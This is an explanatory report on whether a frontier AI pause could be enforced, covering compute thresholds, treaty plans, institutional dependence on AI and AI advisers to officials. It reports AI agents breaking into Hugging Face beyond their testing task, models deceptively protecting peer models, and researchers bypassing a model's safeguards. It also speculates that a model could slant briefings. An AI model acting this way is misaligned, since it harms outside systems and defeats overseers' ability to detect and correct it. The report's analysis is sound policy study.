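# Whether a pause on frontier AI development can be enforced once AI systems are embedded in decision-making

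## What a pause would have to stop, and what makes it late

A pause on frontier AI development is a halt to building AI models more capable than the best existing ones. Under most proposals, people could keep using existing models. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories kept training stronger models, and no government imposed a moratorium. Companies did not pause until 2026, and they did so for other reasons.

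A six-month pause in 2023 would mostly have delayed a few companies' next products. Three years later, businesses and government offices use AI for daily work, and AI systems carry out part of the research that produces their successors. People inside the industry are now calling for restraint too. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that on July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. A pause that grew out of such an effort would come late, and whether anyone could enforce it depends first on what it has to stop.

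### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run it. In 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and described how it built the model. V4-Pro is a convenient example because the leading American companies rarely publish comparable details. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports that the model has 1.6 trillion of these numbers (parameters), of which 49 billion are active at any one step, and that its main training run used 33 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The company estimated that the model trailed the frontier in reasoning by about 3 to 6 months.

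Training is the computation that sets the weights. The model predicts each next token in a large batch of texts, software compares the predictions with the real tokens, and one small correction to the weights follows for the whole batch. The cycle then repeats with fresh text, many thousands of times over. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V4-Pro this gives

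$6 \times (4.9 \times 10^{10}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 9.7 \times 10^{24}$

floating-point operations (FLOP), or roughly $10^{25}$. The true figure is probably higher, because the rule leaves out the tuning that follows the main run and some of the work of handling long texts.

Inference means running the finished model to get answers or actions from it. It takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so V4-Pro needs around $10^{11}$ operations per token. Training it took about as many operations as generating 100 trillion tokens with it. Largely the same chips can be used for training and inference. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two countries, Gan (2026) describes a laboratory as dividing its compute (its chips and the work they do) among serving customers, research into stronger models and research into safety. A count of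 the chips therefore shows how much a laboratory could do, but not which of the three it is doing.

Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one, and this gap matters a great deal for enforcement. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, each performing a realistic $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, would need almost fifty years to repeat V4-Pro's main training run. But their combined memory is about 1.3 terabytes, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte, so the same chips could just about hold and run such a model. Barnett's general figures are 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model and a single cluster of a few chips to run one.

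Algorithmic progress narrows the gap from the training side, as better methods reach the same capability with less compute. The estimates Barnett collects range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction in compute each year. Training a model as capable as V4-Pro would take a tenth as much compute after about two years at the low end, and after about seven months at the high end.

### What a pause could stop

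Large training runs are the natural target for a pause because they need thousands of specialised chips and months of work. A law or treaty can set a training threshold, a limit on the compute that one run may use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. V4-Pro used roughly ten times that much compute, and even DeepSeek-R1, from early 2025, used about four times the limit.

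A ban on large training runs becomes less effective over time if AI research continues, since each improvement in method lets a permitted run produce a stronger model. Scher and colleagues take the threefold yearly saving in compute as the normal pace, but point out that progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. They would therefore restrict research as well. Under the agreement examined in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up research on frontier capabilities but could keep serving their existing models. A ban on research is harder to police than a ban on training runs, because people can develop new ideas without using large amounts of electricity.

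Release is separate from both. A company can train a model and keep it for its own use, including its own research, so a ban on releases alone would let development continue out of public view. Once a company publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) records that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and that the weights were public ten days later. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places the model very near the frontier at the time. An order to Moonshot today would not remove the copies other people hold.

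Most pause proposals deliberately permit the use of existing models, but a pause that begins late may have to become a shutdown to work at all. Barnett's argument implies that permitting use makes sense only while the existing models are not themselves a serious danger. Once a model can do AI research on its own, running it is a way of continuing development, so governments would have to control inference too, even on clusters small enough to escape notice. If inspectors cannot tell training from inference, the last resort he describes is to switch the chips off and let the rival's inspectors confirm it, which would also cut off service to customers.

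### What it takes to enforce one

Enforcing a pause takes four steps, and all of them must work. Someone with authority orders the stop, the companies and agencies under that order comply, others can verify that they comply, and someone responds to any breach in time.

The order has to cover enough countries to matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the United States and China stopped together, the next contender would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The companies that expect to earn their money from the next model then have to comply, as does any military or intelligence programme that a government runs for itself. The third step, verification, means checking other parties' conduct without relying on their word, and the hardest case is a covert project, meaning development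 hidden from the inspectors.

A breakout is the resumption of forbidden work, in secret or openly, to gain a lead. The response window is the time between discovering a breakout and the point at which a response would be too late. *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* puts the lead time at months if the violator has to train a new model, and at days or even seconds if adapting or misusing an existing one is enough. Even months is a short time for a security dispute between nuclear powers.

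Weakness at a later step also undermines the earlier ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a paper by Oxford researchers, argues that whether states can agree at all may depend on whether each can check the other. A president who cannot tell whether a rival has stopped has good reason not to order a pause, and an inspector's finding deters nobody if it arrives too late for other states to respond.

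### Three ways to be late

A pause becomes late as AI systems become embedded in decision-making, not in any particular year. They become embedded in three places, and each makes a different part of enforcement harder.

A pause is harder to order, and harder to get institutions to comply with, when they depend on AI output. An AI system is embedded when an office or firm relies on it and cannot quickly replace it. In principle, a pause does not affect these users, so a hospital that drafts its records with a model can keep using that model. But firms and investors who have planned around next year's better version will object from the first day, and everyone else will object too if the pause has to extend to inference. Barnett lists societal dependence among the developments that could take away governments' option of restraint. He classes it as difficult to reverse, but treats the political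 influence of AI companies as reversible.

A pause is hardest to verify when AI systems do AI research. Scher and colleagues rely on there being only thousands or tens of thousands of people who can advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview them, protect whistleblowers among them and notice if many disappeared into a secret programme. Barnett observes that restrictions on human researchers become much less effective once models can do the work. A chip running a model that designs experiments also does much the same arithmetic as one running a model that answers customers. Barnett considers the development of a model that can do AI research almost impossible to reverse, because no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

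Automated research also shortens the time available to respond. A takeoff is a period in which progress speeds up because AI does more and more of the research. In Gan's worked scenario it lasts 18 months, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the second half of that progress takes only about the last three months. Gan takes the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, assumes how progress accelerates within them, and offers the result as an illustration rather than an estimate. Still, any acceleration of that general shape would leave only weeks for discovery, argument and reaction. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for full automation range from 2028 to 2033.

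The last place AI may be embedded is government itself, including the bodies that would order and police a pause. If AI systems advise the people who decide, the risk is first to the order, then to verification and response, because each of those ends with an official judging evidence. Supporters of a pause already plan to use such help. The AI Frontiers commentary suggests that inspectors could direct a company's own AI agents to search its records for violations, so the systems under inspection would assist the inspectors. Good advice might also make a wise decision more likely, and some proposals rely on that hope. But the adviser may share a developer, or weights, with the systems whose successors the pause would cancel.

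### Two detailed plans

Scher and colleagues wrote their agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. Besides banning training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, the coalition would approve and monitor every run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Research toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would be illegal, but existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars could continue. The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions at first, and eventually by disrupting the projects. The halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues want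 it in place before AI can automate AI research. They concede that the political will does not exist yet, so they also describe a version introduced in stages.

The other plan lets development go much further before halting it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A" and published in July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race. According to Gan, the scenario has a deal in 2029, a pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and a restart in 2040. Development slows between the deal and the pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, explains that both countries would track down nearly all existing chips, move them into data centres that the other side may audit, and raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same pace. During the pause, expert-level AI systems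 would work on alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the goals that people intend. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause could continue.

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast, as its authors stress. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discusses their estimate of a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like the plan happens. He told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that recommending a good course is worthwhile even if the audience probably won't listen.

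The two plans differ more over how late a pause can come than over any of their numbers. In the Plan A scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have paid jobs by 2036–37 and AI does most research. Plan A also hopes that AI forecasters will be guiding voters and politicians by then. Its pause therefore comes late in all three senses. To compensate, it would build the chip registers and inspections six years earlier, when AI is less embedded in decision-making, so that by 2035 the two governments only have to stop raising a ceiling they already enforce. MIRI's drafters do not trust that sequence, because the dangerous models would already exist by then.

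### Where opinion stands

The AI Frontiers commentary gives the most confident assessment, which is that this is feasible now. It argues that human auditors with broad access to laboratories, their staff and their internal logs could verify detailed limits without any new invention, much as American and Soviet inspectors once counted warheads by hand. On this account, all that is missing is an order to do it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods supports the narrower claim that inspectors could start visiting data centres to count and examine chips almost immediately.

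Others think a pause is feasible if governments prepare for it. The Oxford researchers found that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, but that other agreements would first need major investment in equipment. Plan A would also need preparation, since its monitoring devices would take one or two years to get ready, according to an estimate in Astral Codex Ten. Supporters of auditing would reply that governments can begin without the devices and add them later. How much this disagreement matters depends on how freely each state would let the other's inspectors read its companies' secrets.

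Barnett, who also helped draft the MIRI treaty, warns that governments could lose the ability to enforce a pause and that the time left to preserve it may be running out. Chips could spread too widely to track, methods could improve, and a single dangerous model may be impossible to recall. Because nobody can know when the last chance will pass, he wants governments to act well before it might. His co-drafters also think their treaty would be sufficient if states adopted it soon, but doubt that it would be if they wait.

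Some critics think a pause would be infeasible, harmful or both, whenever it began. Semafor's columnist considered Plan A's cooperative world leaders close to a fairy tale, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* predicts that attempting the plan would both fail to achieve its goals and destroy things worth keeping. Since the 2023 letter, opponents have argued that countries outside a pause would carry on, that chips would pile up during it and cause a sudden jump in capability when it ended, and that a world authority strong enough to prevent all this could become a permanent tyranny. Supporters accept some of these objections. Kokotajlo expects that a collapsed deal could leave those still racing with ten or even a hundred times more compute than before, which is why Plan A would give each side the ability to destroy the other's newest data centres. Scher and colleagues grant that tracking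 chips and researchers gives authoritarians powers they could misuse, but think that a superintelligence controlled by a few people would give them far more.

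## The cost of switching off AI that people already depend on

An office that adopts an AI system can usually go back to its old way of working within the first month. After a few years, it may find this very hard, even if the system still does the same task. If a pause required a government to switch off running systems as well as stop new training, hospitals, banks and the government's own ministries would have to make this difficult change.

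### How dependence builds

In a hypothetical benefits office, ten clerks each spend a fifth of their week summarising case files. A language model takes over the summaries and saves the office two clerks' worth of work. At this stage a failure would do little harm, because the same ten people can start summarising again the next morning.

Suppose an office starts using a model to summarise files, and then two clerks retire and the office does not replace them. New recruits never learn to summarise a file by hand, and the licence for the old document software lapses. The payments department connects its software to the summaries because they arrive in a uniform format. By the third year, withdrawing the model means hiring and training two people, rebuilding the old process, and holding up payments until both are done. The office never saved more than two salaries a year, but a month of missed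 payments to thousands of claimants could easily cost more than that.

A small diary study gives some evidence of how this dependence begins. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days, and analysed the diaries and interviews of ten. Participants put tasks off until the study ended, gave some up, or accepted lower standards in their writing. All ten reported that using the models had impeded their learning of skills. One student would not have taken part if she had had a coding assignment during those days, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Other people's habits also mattered, as when a professor told another student to use a model to get paperwork over with.

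The researchers deliberately picked heavy users, six of the ten participants were students, and the study did not measure output. Four days without the tool is also weak evidence about a long withdrawal. People who know that a tool will be back on Friday can put off work until then, which makes the loss look mild, but they also have no reason to relearn anything, which makes it look severe. Two participants who asked other people for help found it more useful than the model's.

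### How far it has gone

Language models are widely used at work, but much of that use is recent. Oh and colleagues cite a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers already used them on the job. The survey shows how many people have started using AI, but not how many employers have since let go of the staff and software that did the work before.

US government inventories give more detail. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*, workers at the Commerce Department used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to produce analytical reports and charts. The Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for coding, and Customs and Border Protection used Anthropic as one of its suppliers for summarising documents. The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to its entire staff in December 2025, under a deal that cost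 each agency one dollar for a year. At that price, an agency has little reason to consider whether the tool is worth having, let alone how hard it would be to stop using it.

Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* dates Claude's use in federal contracting to 2024 and Anthropic's first direct Pentagon contract to 2025. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to *U.S. Government Bans Use Of Anthropic Products*, by the law firm Taft.

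Investors also depend on AI, because many of them have paid for models that do not exist yet. Barnett cites the current construction of data centres as an investment that assumes continued progress. If training were paused, most of the chips could serve customers instead, but the returns could be lower than investors expected. New models also bring in money quickly. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, a news report from the summer of 2026, credits the July launch of GPT-5.6 with lifting OpenAI's business after a slow start to the year. The company's annualised revenue had risen 35 percent in the quarter to date, to more than $40 billion. Some of that gain probably came from competitors' customers, and a pause that bound every company would stop them all from using new models to win customers from each other. Still, a company can depend heavily on its next model even if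 its customers are content with the current one.

### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model out of service three days after its release. Anthropic had launched two versions of the model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

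Anthropic received the US government's directive on June 12 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and a second model. The ban included the company's own foreign employees. The Miami Herald reported that the Commerce Department's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

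*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same, and objected that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026).

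Service came back in stages. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but kept the right to change the list at any time. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his June 30 letter, which ended the licence requirement for both models after 18 days. Ordinary users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days without it.

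Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted the cyber capabilities of allies, but did not quantify it. Hua measured the loss for programmers in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), using public records from GitHub, a site where developers share code. Anthropic's coding tool can sign a proposed change, called a pull request, with the name of the model that helped write it. This let Hua follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compare them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still generally available, but never Fable 5.

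The main outcome was the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days. Hua measured how this share changed for the Fable 5 users when the model was suspended and when it was restored, and subtracted the change among the other developers over the same days. A general lull in June would then not count as an effect of the suspension.

The Fable 5 users changed models almost immediately. While the model was available, 82.3 percent of their pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9 percent did, and 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8. Their merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than without, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3, so the data are consistent with no effect. These developers did not slow down either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, though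 Hua had no reliable control group for that count.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nearly 93 percent of these developers' pull requests were merged within a week even before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for a better model to raise the rate. In a sample that Hua examined more closely, 95 percent of the changes had been merged by the developer who wrote them, mostly without anyone else's approval. The merge rate might not have changed even if the code had become worse or taken more effort to write. Three days is also too short for an office to reorganise around a model.

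Hua's result is still more useful than the impressions that usually fill this debate. After a brief Claude outage on February 24, a startup founder claimed that Silicon Valley's productivity had fallen 90 percent, according to NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*. The Next Web called the June downgrade significant for coding-heavy work. Hua's figures show no such drop when a developer loses the best model and keeps one that scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding test, but they don't cover developers who lose both models.

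Muhammad Amir, a doctoral researcher in international relations, is more pessimistic in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. He argues that the world may have lost the political capacity to stop AI, citing the suspension as evidence because Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone and rival systems could already reproduce the flaw. The first point hardly shows a lack of capacity, since one letter ended nearly all visible use of Fable 5 within a day. The second is much stronger, because if other models also had the abilities that worried the department, the order removed a product from the market without removing the danger.

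### Removing Claude from the US government

The federal government had begun a slower withdrawal from Claude in February. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for almost anything, but its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses, and the company refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that already relied on it six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products might endanger national security.

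Mondaq points out that Hegseth's announcement was inconsistent. He barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, effective immediately, but expected the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. A few days earlier he had raised the opposite possibility of using the Defense Production Act to designate Anthropic as essential to national security. Officials presumably planned to keep using a product they called a security risk because they believed that dropping it at once would do more harm.

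Agencies that had only recently adopted Claude moved quickly to drop it. Health and Human Services, which had given Claude to all staff less than three months earlier, immediately told them that it would disable the service and preserve their chat histories. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed Anthropic from its testing platform and its list of approved suppliers.

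The Pentagon took longer to stop using Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the later court opinion, dates the removal order to March 6, with a 180-day limit that ran out in early September. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude, which suggests that removal was still under way. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*, published eight months after the designation, quotes a spokesperson confirming that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products.

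It is hard to tell how much of that time was spent replacing the software. The lawsuits may have slowed the work, particularly because a judge in California had ruled for Anthropic in a parallel case in August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found the designation was unlawful retaliation. The spokesperson also didn't say in the statement when the last system was switched off or what the change cost.

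Contractors had a problem similar to the later stages in the benefits office. Taft warned companies that used Claude for proposals, code or document review in federal work that, besides changing vendor, they might have to disclose or undo work already done with it and certify that they no longer used it. Finding every piece of software that a model helped to write is much more laborious than cancelling a subscription.

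Both withdrawals left other AI systems available, so the agencies could move to another supplier and the programmers could move to Opus 4.8. The law firm Steptoe concluded from the June case that a business should not let anything critical depend on a single model. Using several models protects a firm from an order against one company, but not from an order that covers them all. If the Pentagon needed six months or more to replace one supplier with another, going back to people and older software would probably take longer.

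Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT came closer to that situation. Hua notes that researchers have used it as a natural experiment, comparing people with and without access to AI. But ChatGPT had been public only since November 2022, so Italian employers had hardly had time to let staff go or build other systems on its output. An estimate from that ban would mostly measure the loss of a new convenience.

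### If existing models keep running

Supporters of a pause can reply that existing models would keep running, which, as Barnett argues, makes restraint less materially disruptive and politically easier. The clerks in the benefits office would see no change on the day such a pause began.

A working paper published in October 2026 by more than two dozen researchers proposes building this arrangement into the hardware. Two of them, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the statistician William Fithian, explained the plan to Nautilus. For perhaps ten years, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which run models efficiently but restrict the operations needed to train them. Existing chips would remain in use under supervision until the new ones were ready. The supply of AI services could grow during the pause as factories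 made more chips to run the old models.

Whether users would put up with ten years of the same models depends partly on how much they gain from new ones. Hua also examined five upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet model families during 2026, following 1,208 developers for the week before and the week after they switched. The new models typically scored 5 to 18 points higher on the coding test than the ones they replaced, but the developers' merge rate fell by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. They merged an estimated 2.4 percent more changes per week than developers who did not switch, with an interval from 4.9 percent fewer to 10.2 percent more. These comparisons have the same weakness as the June one, because almost everything was merged anyway. Another weakness is that developers chose when to upgrade.

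Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* also reports low spending on Fable 5. In data on 70,000 businesses from the payments company Ramp, the model accounted for just 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue from enterprise clients, far behind the older and cheaper Opus 4.8. After Fable 5 came back, only 26.9 percent of pull requests among Hua's developers named it. Some of that reluctance may be because Anthropic had added a stricter filter and soon charged extra for use.

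But businesses that don't use the most capable model still want better value. Anthropic launched Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model, in late July, and it soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. A pause that also restricted research would probably stop much of the work that makes models like Opus 5 possible. Customers would lose future price cuts as well as new abilities. They might not miss either in the first year, but by the third year, a firm that had planned on AI getting cheaper every year would have reason to complain.

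The reply fails if a model already in use is dangerous. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, or to help build another model that could.

The June order already treated a finished model as the danger, since it took Fable 5 away from users but did not forbid anyone to train another model. It was easy to obey, and programmers barely noticed it, because officials left the substitutes alone. Anthropic's tests found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If the department had judged these models by the same standard, it would have had to withdraw them as well. Competitors tend to catch up with a frontier model within months, so a government that recognises a dangerous ability late may find it in half a dozen products, one or more of them with published weights.

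A government could send users back to the last generation of models it considered safe, instead of leaving everything on or switching everything off. Anthropic already does this on a small scale. When its new filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. This would work for whole institutions only if AI companies kept older models ready to run and customers had not yet built anything those models couldn't handle.

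Even a safe model needs maintenance. After the Amazon report, Anthropic took a little over two weeks to train an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The company also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities at once. A model frozen for ten years would face new attacks with its original filters, so a pause would have to let companies keep training classifiers. These are small enough to fall well below any likely limit on training. However, some safeguards consist of training the model itself to refuse, which is harder to separate from making the model better. Anthropic's new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding than the old one did, and a decade of such patches could leave a frozen model noticeably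 less useful.

A model's knowledge also goes out of date, because it learns from texts written up to a certain date and its users have to supply anything newer. An office can easily handle a changed tax rate by pasting the current rules into each request. This works less well for a new programming language or a decade of medical research, which would affect thousands of different answers. Regular updates would solve the problem, but each one is a training run, and inspectors would have to decide whether it had only refreshed the model's knowledge or also made it more capable.

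## Deciding to pause when AI systems advise the decision-makers

An inspector deciding whether an update made a model more capable would probably use other AI systems to run the tests and sort the results. The officials who order a pause may also have help from AI systems. The Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension of Fable 5, used Claude.

A decision to pause involves several steps. Somebody notices a warning sign, staff turn the evidence into a briefing, officials weigh it, the government issues an order, and companies carry it out. AI systems already do some of this work and could do much more. They could also mislead people at every step. The evidence for these dangers ranges from large experiments to speculation.

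### Noticing the warning sign

AI companies run many models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own by writing code and using other software. Agents produce far more text than employees can read, so companies use automated monitors to scan it and alert a person when something looks wrong. A government that relied on company reports would learn of a danger only after the company had noticed it.

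In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to find evidence that some of its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents broke in while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and the intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data. One of OpenAI's internal monitors raised an alert on July 19, and the company found the evidence on July 20.

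The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* gives a similar timeline from people familiar with the investigation. OpenAI said the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, the company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public.

One case can't show how long such discoveries usually take, and OpenAI says it has improved its monitoring since. But this warning sign involved a victim with a strong reason to look for an intruder. If a model became unexpectedly good at AI research inside its developer's data centre, nobody outside the company would raise the alarm.

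### Writing the briefing

Suppose the monitors work, and the evidence runs to 4,000 pages of test results and agent records. A minister might read a four-page summary, which a model can write in a minute.

A summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. It might leave out two alarming tests, or describe them as preliminary, and an official would have to check the 4,000 pages it summarizes to find out. Most such gaps would be ordinary mistakes. The greater worry is that a misaligned model, with goals of its own, might slant the summary on purpose if the evidence concerned the model itself or its successors.

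Experiments provide some evidence that models can behave like this. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, acted to protect another model when nobody had given them that goal. Some of this behaviour was deceptive, such as deliberately putting errors into answers or pretending to share the users' aims. Fortune (2026) reports two explanations that the researchers considered. The models may have picked up the habit of protecting others, even strangers, from human writing, or they may be generally reluctant to harm other agents. Either tendency could affect a briefing on whether to shut a model down, even without a desire for power.

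These situations were staged, and no one has documented a model slanting a real government briefing about a pause, so that danger is still conjecture. It could also arise more simply, without a misaligned model, if a developer trained its product to describe the industry's risks in reassuring terms. If several ministries used the same product, they would all receive the same slant, and each might take the others' agreement as confirmation.

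### Weighing the advice

Even an honest AI adviser can do harm if officials trust it too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. People may fail to act because no alert sounded, or they may act on a wrong recommendation. Researchers have measured this bias many times, mostly in tasks much simpler than deciding whether to pause AI development.

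The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Both conditions would be common in a busy ministry that had chosen to buy an AI system.

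*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

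In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. These rates understate the bias because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Neither group changed its answer much more often for an AI system than for a human analyst. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had gone through extensive testing.

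Both groups also kept their own answer against correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, an unjustified distrust of machines, but concede that some participants may just have been confident in their first answer. The number of trials suggests that the count includes trials where participants had agreed with the AI from the start, so the figure probably overstates the distrust.

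Training may partly explain the cadets' better performance, as the researchers believe, but the comparison can't prove it. The cadets were already better at recognising the aircraft, though the statistical model adjusted for that, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

Officials considering a pause would have a harder task than either group. Kahn and colleagues measured the bias only in trials where participants could check the advice against the picture, but a minister who reads that a model can't yet automate AI research has no comparable way to check the claim. Officials might also be least inclined to question an AI adviser that had been right about many smaller matters. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more errors from this bias with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.

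### Winning support for the order

A president convinced that a pause is needed still needs legislators, companies and voters to go along with the order. Opponents will try to change these groups' minds, and AI makes that easier. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint and warns that they may use their own systems to influence the public. He cites a case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

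The best measurements of AI persuasion come from researchers at Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute and other institutions. Their paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated.

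Compared with the control conversation, members of the public moved opinion by an extra 4.7 points, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the AI systems by about 13. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours and could win up to £1,000. After further coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, they reached 9.7 points, still about four points behind the AI systems.

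The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from writing more text, faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants were hardly any more likely to think the other side had made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Researchers disagree on whether tailoring messages to each person also helps, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

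AI could also persuade people to give money away. In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, while professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

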